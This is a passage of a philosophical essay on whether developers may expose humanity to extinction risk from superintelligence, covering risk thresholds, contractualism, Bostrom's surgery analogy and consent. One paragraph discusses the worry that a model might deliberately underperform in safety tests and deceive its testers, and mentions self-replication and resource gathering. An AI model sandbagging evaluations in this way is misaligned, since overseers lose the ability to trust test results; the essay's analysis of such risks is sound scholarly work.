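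The limit must also apply to the combined probability of all the ways the catastrophe could happen. A 2% chance of extinction might consist of a 0.5% chance from each of four causes, such as an engineered disease or a war, and a company that assessed each cause separately could report that each was under 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes a similar objection to theories on which we should ignore improbable events, since which events count as improbable depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

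### Spending the Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his "Faust parameter", the risk of extinction he would accept from continued AI development, at 2%. If the risk is lower than that, he does not think it is a good enough reason to halt development. Häggström reports that Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and AI might save us from them.

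This is the kind of reason Jonas's exception would require, since it is about averting a disaster. It is also quite demanding, because if survival is the only aim, a 2% extinction risk from AI is worth taking only if AI reduces the extinction risk from everything else by more than about two percentage points. Anyone who thinks the other dangers add up to less than that needs to count additional benefits to justify the risk, and the argument is then about improvement again.

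Häggström won't give a Faust parameter of his own, but he warns against applying one to each new model. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity's chance of having survived would be about 49% (0.98^35).

Aaronson's number is for continued development as a whole, so this objection applies only to careless use of it. If a total risk of 2% were divided equally among 35 releases, each could have a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. No company could work out its share without knowing what its rivals planned to release.

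Current estimates are also far above the 2% that Aaronson would tolerate. Hubinger's is more than 10% for the next decade. Someone who accepts both numbers should want development to stop, even if they don't accept the rights-based argument.

### A constraint that grows stronger

The remaining option is to let the constraint vary in strength. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that even absolute moral rules can be combined with orthodox expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

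In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, each additional life saved adds less value, and the total never exceeds 100. Killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000, so no number of lives saved can justify killing someone for certain. But a 10% risk of killing someone counts as minus 100, so saving enough lives can justify risks up to about 10%.

The limit these numbers set for extinction is less clear. If each of eight billion deaths counts as minus 1,000, the total is minus eight trillion, and no benefit could justify a risk above one in 80 billion. If we compare the benefits with the complaint of one person at a time, the limit stays at 10%. The answer depends on whether wrongs to different people add up, which McCarthy also found hard to settle. The figures are invented, but the same question arises for any theory of this kind.

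The cap on benefits also has a drawback. Once the expected benefits of AI come close to the cap of 100, curing another thousand diseases adds almost nothing to the total, which is hard to justify to people who have those diseases. Without a cap, however, a good enough future could justify almost any gamble, so the constraint would no longer be absolute.

Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories which give some moral considerations absolute priority can still offer satisfactory guidance in risky situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoids the paralysing results by neglecting very small probabilities. That would let people cross the street, but it faces Barrington's objection about how to divide up the possibilities.

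Some philosophers doubt that expected utility can capture constraints at all. In its usual form, the theory gives an outcome the same value no matter how likely the alternatives were, so a reckless gamble that ends well is as good as never having gambled. Premise 1 implies the opposite, so to express it the theory would have to count the exposure to risk itself as a wrong, even in outcomes where everybody lives.

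Despite these difficulties, a constraint that grows stronger as the risk rises seems the most plausible of the three. It allows the small risks of ordinary life, treats a 10% risk of extinction as vastly worse than a risk of one in a million, and has no threshold at 1% that a company could stay just below. But opponents of AI who adopt it can't say how much risk is permissible without discussing AI's benefits.

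### One in a million, eight billion times

McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes a one in a million risk on Jones, and few people would change their plans to avoid a risk that small. If a model has the same chance of killing all eight billion of us, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product.

He still doesn't conclude that the risk is forbidden. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss is the method of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal reward should persuade us to believe in God. Decision theorists have never agreed on when to trust this method. The expected loss also grows quickly if we include future generations. With Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, the same one-in-a-million chance amounts to ten billion expected deaths.

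Two risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in how likely they are to kill anyone. Suppose a factory's pollution gives each person on Earth a separate one in a million chance of dying. About 8,000 people will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. The AI model poses the same risk to each person and the same expected number of deaths, but it has a one in a million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. A rule that limits the probability of killing anyone would therefore forbid the factory and might allow the AI model, which seems backwards to anyone who thinks extinction is worse than 8,000 separate deaths.

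A limit on risk has to specify which risk it covers. The risk to each person is the natural measure for a theory of individual rights, but it ignores how many people are exposed. Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk would allow exposing a great many people to a risk just below it but forbid exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if the first choice is sure to hurt somebody. Regulators who wanted to use the rights-based argument would probably need one limit on the risk to each person and a much stricter one on the risk to humanity as a whole.

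### What physicists were willing to accept

The physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoirs that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. This resembles Jonas's position without the exception. But the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project only if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Given the world's population in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

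It is unclear how much the figure influenced anyone at the time, since the physicists' report on igniting the atmosphere gives no such probability. The justification had also changed by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier and there was no longer a danger of a Nazi bomb.

Particle colliders led to a more careful argument. Around 1999, some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below one in 50 million, which they found reassuring. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in 2004 that this bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths. He found that to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk could be no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations counted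 for nothing.

Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, and Compton's is billions of times Kent's. Some of the gap reflects the difference in benefits, because a collider offers knowledge about particles and AI might cure diseases, but this can hardly explain all of it. The physicists were also discussing dangers they expected to rule out almost completely, which would have made a strict limit easier to set.

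### Who has to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on AI developers, as we already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it.

Not everyone accepts that AI should be treated this way. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that such dismissals ignore a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. It agrees with *Nature* that regulators must also address present harms.

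This principle can be taken too far. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, observes that existential risks seem to give us virtually unlimited reasons to investigate and respond to them, so that we ought to abandon every other project for each scenario. To avoid that, the burden of proof should shift to developers only when there is some positive evidence of danger. The risk estimates published by people who build AI seem sufficient, unless we think they are all mistaken or insincere. Asking a company to justify its next model is also a more modest demand than asking everyone to abandon their other projects.

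It is harder to say what developers could offer as proof. Defenders of colliders had an excellent argument from nature, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either. Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. The closest thing to a natural record is the history of our own species, which Klotz (2026) considers a poor one in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves, while horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years without general intelligence. Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned AI might inherit the danger. However, one species is very little evidence, and its history is almost no help in estimating how likely an AI is to kill us.

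Developers' record of releasing models without catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, because 35 safe releases would be unsurprising even if each had carried a risk of several percent. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, one would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, one would need about three million. These figures also hold only if the next model is no more dangerous than the last, and developers build each new model to be more capable.

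The companies' main evidence comes from tests before release. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous models, rated each model from low to critical in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- the ability to act autonomously

The overall rating was the highest of the four ratings. Such tests help show what a model can do, but nobody can check a rating of "high" against a limit of 1% or one in a million, because it is not a probability.

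Häggström's two deeper objections are that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model might deliberately perform badly in a test. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Test results are trustworthy only if the model is neither able nor inclined to deceive its testers, which is a large part of what the tests were supposed to establish. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that further research was needed. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the report on igniting the atmosphere.

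A theoretical proof of safety would be better, but it could contain mistakes, as Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out about collider safety. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, the calculation can't by itself make us confident that the risk is that low. The remaining risk depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is if the calculation is flawed.

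No method yields an agreed probability, so people have to decide what to do while experts disagree. A sceptic might give the pessimists only a one in ten chance of being right about a 10% risk, and otherwise see no danger. That still leaves a 1% risk of extinction. To reach Compton's three in a million, the sceptic would have to be 99.997% sure that the pessimists are wrong, and the tests that companies now run cannot justify that much confidence.

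## Whether the gamble can be justified to each person

People accept large risks when they expect to gain enough from them. Nick Bostrom thinks nearly everyone alive stands to gain from the AI gamble, and if he is right, premise 3 is false. Developers could then tell each person that the gamble is good for them, which is a much better justification than saying it is good for humanity on balance.

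### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is a bad comparison for AI, because someone who refuses to play stays alive, while refusing superintelligence won't keep anyone alive for long. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades.

Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient may live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. He could die on the operating table, but if the surgery succeeds, he will live many more years in better health. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that does what we want could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so in his analogy ordinary mortality is the disease and building AI is the operation.

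Bostrom uses a person-affecting standard here, counting only the interests of people who exist now. His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person would live 40 more years, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the attempt to build it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's annual risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

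Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it gives a person 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x, so it raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.03, approximately, so the gamble lengthens the average life if the risk is below about 97%. Most published estimates of the risk from people inside the AI companies are far below this.

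The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence cures many diseases but cannot stop ageing, and success adds only 20 years. Then x must be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. This is still above the top of Amodei's range. Better lives also raise the limit. Bostrom's general condition is

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> · m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> · m<sub>0</sub>),

where q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly risks of dying. If success adds only 20 years but makes life twice as good, the limit rises from 33% to 67%.

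An argument addressed to each person can't rely on averages, because a child has more to lose than the average adult. But if a ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her cares only about the expected length of her life, she should accept any risk below 95% for a chance at 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to her life, her limit is about 22%. A 10% risk is a bad bet for her only under quite pessimistic assumptions about the benefits.

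Superintelligence might not defeat ageing, and its owners might not give the treatment to everyone. Bostrom's model also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas supporters of a conditional pause want to build it later and more safely, if at all. A patient who prefers surgery today to no surgery may still prefer to wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom later models how long the wait should be. The surgeon also needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. These objections don't refute the central claim that people who refuse the gamble will die anyway, and that this changes what we can justify to them.

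### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualism is the view that an act is right if we can justify the principle behind it to each person. Its best-known defender, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We judge whether someone can reasonably reject a principle by comparing her objection with other individuals' objections to the alternatives.

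We may not add those objections together. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), gives the example of killing a man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing Bob is wrong because he has a very serious objection to dying, while each of the ten million has only a trivial objection to leaving him alone. A consequentialist who adds up the discomfort might conclude otherwise if enough people were affected.

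This seems to be the theory the rights-based argument needs, since it doesn't let developers outweigh one person's death with small benefits to billions of others. But Scanlon's test is hard to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. The philosopher Johann Frick invented a set of cases to show this, which Korbinian Rüger discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

A virus will kill one million children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can produce only one of three:

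- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names we know, because of their genes.

Most people would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. Frick defends this choice by considering one child at a time. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and that for her full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8, and death as 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child.

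This is the ex ante version of contractualism, which judges a person's complaint by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The ex post version judges it by the harm she actually suffers. We expect about 1,000 children to die from Vaccine 2, and at least one is practically certain to. That child's complaint is about death, which is worse than a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist has to choose Vaccine 1.

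The two versions also differ on Vaccine 3. About as many children die as with Vaccine 2, and ex post contractualists will probably find the two vaccines equally bad. Frick thinks Vaccine 3 is much worse, because we would be knowingly leaving particular children to die. Their prospects are hopeless from the start, so we can't tell them that the vaccine was a good bet.

Ex post contractualism has implausible consequences outside medicine too. Endörfer describes people who live under a flight path and never fly. Over the years, a falling piece of an aeroplane is almost certain to maim one of them. That person's complaint is much stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to take the train. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to require a ban on air travel, which is the paralysis problem again.

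If the ex ante version is correct, Bostrom's model looks like a contractualist argument for building superintelligence. Ageing corresponds to the virus in Frick's example and AI to the vaccine, though AI is much riskier than Frick's vaccine and offers much more.

### Victims nobody can name

The main objection to ex ante contractualism is that it can make terrible acts look acceptable when we don't know whom they will harm. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can clear the mine safely, but you will catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being the victim, which makes his complaint a tenth as strong as yours, so on the ex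 ante view you may leave the mine where it is. If you knew which labourer was going to step on it, you would have to clear it, and it is hard to believe that your duty depends on knowing who the victim will be.

In Rüger's version, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The thick glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would leave those 25 people slightly disfigured for life. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would say you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and any of the hostages might be in the ordinary one. Rüger sets life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52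 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

Rüger thinks contractualism was supposed to prevent one person from dying to spare many others a minor injury. The number of other hostages matters only because it makes each hostage less likely to be the victim, and it doesn't reduce the harm to the one who dies.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of a similar problem. A rule that let doctors choose a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since each of us would probably benefit from the research and escape the experiments. Frick replies that a policy has to be justifiable to each person at every stage, and that the experiments fail this test at the stage where doctors hold down an unwilling subject. This reply doesn't help with the glass boxes, where there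 is only one stage.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a compromise. Suppose we could release a dust cloud that would kill the one person in California with a certain genetic predisposition. Even if we don't know who that is, a particular person is already certain to die if we release the dust, so Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full. If a truly random roulette wheel determines the victim instead, he discounts the complaint, because no particular person is certain to die until the wheel is spun.

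It is not obvious how to apply this to AI. When a company releases a model, everyone may already be doomed by a flaw in it. But our uncertainty differs from that in the dust case, where we know that someone will die but not who. With AI, we don't know whether the model has such a flaw, only that everyone would die if it does.

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He judges complaints ex post but lets people complain about the risk they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. Smith can therefore complain about the game of Russian roulette in Thomson's example, although it left him unharmed. If the gun had fired, he would also have had a complaint about his death. Suikkanen's view fits premise 1 well.

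In the vaccine case, a child who gets Vaccine 1 can complain about her paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of paralysis. A child who dies from Vaccine 2 can complain about his death but only about a 0.1% risk. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, her complaint is stronger overall and we should choose Vaccine 2. Suikkanen doesn't say how much weight they carry. He regards this as an advantage, because some version of his view will match the right answers, whatever they are. But it also means that his view doesn't settle whether a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable. Bostrom could even use it against a pause, since people who die of old age during a permanent pause would also have faced a near-certain risk of dying that way.

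### When everyone shares one fate

The unlucky labourer, the hostage in the ordinary glass box and the subject of the experiments all suffer so that others can be better off. But if a superintelligence kills everyone, each person loses about 40 years of life on average, and nobody is left to benefit.

People could also have a complaint against a permanent ban, even though the ex post complaint against developers may seem overwhelming. If the AI works as Bostrom hopes, everyone gains about 1,360 years, and people who would have missed those years under a ban could complain about it. An ex post contractualist has to weigh both complaints and decide how much a complaint counts if the harm will probably never happen.

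Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should discount complaints about harms that may not happen. He imagines a gas with a one in forty million chance of becoming toxic and killing all forty million Californians. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as with the roulette wheel. But with the wheel, someone is certain to die, so that person's complaint counts in full. With the gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying, so all the complaints are trivial. An ex post contractualist who discounts this way has to allow the gas and may have to forbid the wheel.

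The same reasoning applies to larger risks. If a polluting factory is practically certain to kill someone, its victims have undiscounted ex post complaints, but when everyone shares a 10% risk of extinction, each person's complaint is only a tenth as strong. Endörfer similarly limits ex post complaints to foreseeable harms, meaning harms that at least one person is almost certain to suffer. Extinction isn't foreseeable in this sense if its risk is only 10%.

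When everyone shares a risk, the ex ante and ex post complaints are the same size once ex post contractualists discount for probability. Their view then gives people no extra protection against extinction. On Bostrom's figures, if developers build superintelligence, each person can complain about a 10% chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of 4 years. If they never build it, she can complain about a 90% chance of missing 1,360 years, an expected loss of 1,224 years.

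Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about funding AI safety. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund research that halves a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. But either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which exactly 50 people die. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save fifty others, because he is almost certain that his donation will save nobody. Curran thinks that anyone who refuses to add up small complaints should tell Arthur to pay for the treatment.

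Some philosophers allow us to add up complaints if each is serious enough to be relevant to the competing complaint. Curran tests relevance by asking whether a person could refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would save someone else from the larger one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing to help would expose him to a tiny risk of being hit by a car. He has to cross, so a complaint about a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a complaint about a large one.

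Curran's case concerns a failure to reduce a very small risk, whereas AI developers create a risk that may be very large. If crossing the road meant a 10% chance of death, most of us would not blame Harry for staying where he was. A complaint about a 10% risk of extinction is serious enough to count by Curran's own test, and we could add eight billion such complaints together. But the same eight billion people would also have complaints about losing the benefits of AI. Adding up the complaints increases both totals without changing which is greater, so the comparison still depends on what each person should want for herself.

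Sharing one fate therefore weakens the complaint against developers in one respect, since nobody can say that the developers sacrificed her for the rest of us. The strongest objections to ex ante contractualism are all about such sacrifices, so they don't apply here. But sharing one fate also strengthens the complaint, because the loss is worse for each person. When someone dies in an ordinary accident, her children and friends usually survive, and other people can carry on some of what she cared about. In an extinction she loses all of that too. These are losses to her, so a contractualist can count them, but Bostrom's model leaves them out because it includes only the length and quality of her life.

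The objections about sacrifice apply again if the gains are unequal or the catastrophe leaves survivors. Suppose an AI system leads to cures for many diseases but also helps somebody start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Each person's risk of dying was only about 1.25%, and ex ante the system may have been a good bet for everyone. Even so, the people who die lose their lives to a system whose cures benefit others. Endörfer adds that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims would deserve full compensation. He imagines an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm to falling aeroplane debris. If Jeb's complaint is only about his one in a million risk, it seems that the airlines owe him a millionth of what an arm is worth, which Endörfer calls callous.

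Contractualists can't strengthen the case against extinction by appealing to the trillions of people who might live in the future. Under their theory, only individuals can object to a principle, and only to what it does to them. People who are never born because humanity dies out can't have a complaint. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, applying contractualism to human extinction, concludes that extinction is wrong because of the death and distress of people who already exist. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that we should mainly try to improve the very distant future.

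A contractualist who wants a pause therefore has to show that the gamble is not good enough for people alive today.

### How cautious people are

Life expectancy is a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. The flip wouldn't change their life expectancy, and the money would make it favourable in expectation. People would refuse because they value the years they already expect more than additional years after those.

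Economists often represent this kind of caution with a formula. If L is the number of years a person has left, they can measure its value to her as L<sup>1−γ</sup>, where γ (gamma) is a number that describes how cautious she is. When γ is 0, every year counts equally. As γ gets closer to 1, extra years are worth less and less compared with the first few. She should accept the gamble on superintelligence if

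(1 − x) · 1400<sup>1−γ</sup> > 40<sup>1−γ</sup>,

so the highest risk she should accept is 1 − (40/1400)<sup>1−γ</sup>. The table gives this limit for four values of γ, and the corresponding limit if success adds only 20 years.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk for 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 7% | 0.8% |

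These numbers are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that life is equally good with and without superintelligence and that a year in the distant future matters as much as a year now. Bostrom uses the same kind of formula in his more detailed models, but with years adjusted for quality and discounted for time.

He uses γ values of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35, from research in health economics. Even at 0.35, the limit for 1,400 years is about 90%, so ordinary caution hardly weakens his argument if superintelligence can stop ageing. The limit falls below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% only when γ is close to 1.

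It is hard to say whether anyone is that cautious. A person with a γ of 0.98 would refuse a treatment that doubled her remaining 40 years if its risk of death were above 1.4%. Some people would surely refuse at that level of risk, but the typical person in Bostrom's sources would accept a risk of up to 40%, which sounds reckless. One reason to distrust all such figures is that nobody has lived for 1,400 years, so people may have no idea how much they want to reach 800, even if they know how much they want to reach 80. Someone who sees little value in the later centuries may be as cautious as the person in the table when offered 1,400 years, but behave like most other people when offered 60.

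If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, even moderate caution greatly lowers the acceptable risk of extinction. With a γ of 0.26, a 10% risk is acceptable but a 30% risk is not. With a γ of 0.9, any risk above 4% is too high. Defenders of the gamble therefore have to show that AI will extend life enormously, not only that it will improve medicine.

### Whose attitude should decide

At a 10% risk and a prize of 1,400 years, someone with a γ of 0.26 should want developers to go ahead, and someone with a γ of 0.98 should want them to stop. They can agree about every fact and both be reasonable. With ordinary surgery, one of them could accept and the other decline, but developers can't build a superintelligence for only one of them.

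Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, studies how far we should defer to people's own attitudes to risk when we choose for them. In one of his examples, two people are moderately ill. One medicine will cure one of them completely and do nothing for the other, and each has an even chance of being cured. A second medicine will certainly give both a partial recovery. Full health counts as 10, the illness as 0 and partial recovery as 5, so both medicines have the same expected value for each patient.

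It seems wrong to give the patients the second medicine if both enjoy risk and prefer the first, or to give them the first if both are cautious. But the possible outcomes give the same amounts of health to the same people in either case. Cibinel concludes that we cannot always respect people's shared preferences if we think only welfare matters in an outcome. This is a problem for settling the AI question by calculating life expectancy, because people who know all the figures may still unanimously prefer the safer option.

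Cibinel defends deferring to people's attitudes to risk only when everyone affected shares the same evidence, is fully rational, knows what is good for them and agrees about which option they prefer. None of these conditions holds for AI. Christiano and Newport disagree about the size of the danger, most people have not studied it, and some would welcome the gamble while others would be horrified by it. Cibinel also proves that, even when people do agree, any theory that respects their attitudes to risk either fails to respect the value of welfare in some important way or gives some people's welfare priority over others' because of those attitudes, including in choices that involve no risk.

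Contractualists might say that the cautious person can veto the gamble, because nobody can justify it to her. But the bold person could object to a permanent ban in the same way, since on his own view of the odds he loses a great deal. Scanlon's theory doesn't help us choose between them, because it rules out objections based on a person's own peculiar tastes and allows only reasons that anyone in the same situation would have, such as wanting to avoid injury. Everyone has a reason not to die early, and nearly everyone has a reason to want a longer life, but the theory doesn't determine how much risk of an early death a person should accept for a chance at a longer life.

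Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the proposal that when we choose for other people, we should adopt their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise avoid risk. Many of us treat friends' money this way. We don't know the attitudes of most of the eight billion people whom AI endangers, so the proposal seems to count against the gamble.

Mogensen notes that philosophers have also used this proposal to argue that preventing extinction is less desirable than it seems, because a long future for humanity could turn out very badly. That argument concerns risks to future people. Most people alive today would have a fairly predictable few decades left if superintelligence were never built, whereas building it soon would give them either centuries more or an early death. Someone choosing cautiously for them would refuse the gamble unless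 the chance of extinction was small, although the table suggests that only a very cautious person would refuse a 5% risk if the prize really was 1,400 years of life.

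## What would count as consent or authorization

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when sure that the operation is in the patient's interest. If the patient understands the odds and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if the refusal is a mistake. The comparison is therefore awkward for developers, because it suggests that good odds alone don't give them permission to proceed.

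In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, that Bostrom's version of the surgery leaves the timing to a utilitarian planner and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", but that someone can still analyse the tradeoffs to inform it. In the same way, one can study the consequences of building superintelligence without settling who ought to decide. He added that the processes that determine the outcome probably won't be morally optimal or maximally legitimate, so the main question may be how various people can nudge them.

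This is a fair defence of the paper, since a doctor who explains survival rates isn't operating on anyone. But it also grants the point that premise 4 depends on. If the patient makes the final decision, a developer can use Bostrom's figures to persuade people but not to decide for them. The real process will probably be illegitimate, but that doesn't justify developers in going ahead. I may expect a surgeon to operate without asking me, and hope that he does it well, without thinking he has a right to operate.

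### A veto for everyone

Actual consent, in the most literal sense, would mean asking every person on Earth and going ahead only if they all agree. Doctors need this kind of consent from each competent patient, and philosophers have debated whether engineers need something similar from bystanders. Häggström cites general discussions by Sven Ove Hansson and Jukka Varelius, and one by Pak-Hang Wong about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. Individual households couldn't opt out of the altered climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superintelligence in this literature, because it could also have enormous effects on virtually everyone.

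Hansson described the central dilemma in a 2006 paper. If everyone can veto a project, nobody can carry out projects that affect many people, but if a project can go ahead without everyone's agreement, some people face a risk they have refused. Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call the second arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

A little arithmetic shows how strict a universal veto would be. Suppose superintelligence were so attractive that each of eight billion people had only a one in a billion chance of refusing. The probability that nobody refuses is

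(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−8</sup> ≈ 0.03%.

People could also refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger. For example, anyone could withhold their signature to demand a billion dollars.

Suppose we require only 99% agreement, which no government has ever had in a free election. That leaves 80 million people who said no. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected number of deaths among them is eight million.

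Häggström concludes that medical informed consent doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies, because a general veto would have stopped the technological progress that made us rich. A general veto would have done so if it covered every risk, however small. But a right that covers only large, uncompensated and one-sided risks would let people veto very few projects. A new railway, for example, doesn't expose everyone alive to a 10% chance of death, so supporters of the rights-based argument could insist on unanimity for superintelligence and still allow railways.

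Anyone who requires every person's consent would have to accept that one person could stop everyone else from having AI for as long as the risk remained serious. Häggström says that requiring literally everyone's consent amounts to a blanket prohibition, which even he finds "a bit much". Hansson's test, whether a risky activity belongs to a fair social system that works to each person's advantage, is one way to protect individuals without giving each of them a veto.

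### Consent by using a chatbot

Hundreds of millions of people choose to use ChatGPT and its competitors, and some defenders of the companies infer that the public has already consented. Philosophers call this tacit consent, meaning permission that people give through their actions. For example, sitting down in a barber's chair gives him permission to cut your hair, even if you don't say so.

Sitting in a barber's chair signals consent to a haircut because everyone understands what it means. It is much less clear what someone agrees to by asking a chatbot for a recipe. She may never have heard that the company's own staff think its work could kill her. Even if she has, asking an existing model for a recipe doesn't mean she consents to the company using its profits to build a future system that outperforms all humans.

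People also use AI because they feel they have to. A translator whose competitors work twice as fast with AI may use it too and still wish that nobody had invented it. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The translator can change careers to avoid using AI, but that wouldn't protect her from the risks of superintelligence.

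Tacit consent also can't cover people who have never used AI. A farmer who has never been online would die in the same catastrophe as a daily user. If using AI counts as consenting to the risk, we would expect not using it to count as refusing, and the companies would still lack permission from billions of people.

### What people would say if they understood the odds

Hypothetical consent is the permission a person would give if asked and well informed. A surgeon relies on it when he operates on an unconscious woman with internal bleeding, assuming that she would agree if she could. A developer could easily use Bostrom's calculations to argue for hypothetical consent, though Bostrom doesn't present them that way. The argument would be that anyone who understood that superintelligence offered 1,400 years of life at a 10% risk would surely accept, so there is no need to ask.

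The obvious reply is that billions of people can be asked about AI, whereas the surgeon has to guess whether the woman would consent because she is unconscious and will die if he waits. Although many people will die during any delay, asking them wouldn't take decades. And once a patient has refused an operation, the doctor can't appeal to what she would have said if she were better informed. He may explain the operation again and hope that she changes her mind.

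Universal agreement is also doubtful. Häggström expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most wouldn't name any percentage and would find the question absurd. One could reply that they are confused and that their true preferences match Bostrom's model, but Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone for the chance to give people very long lives.

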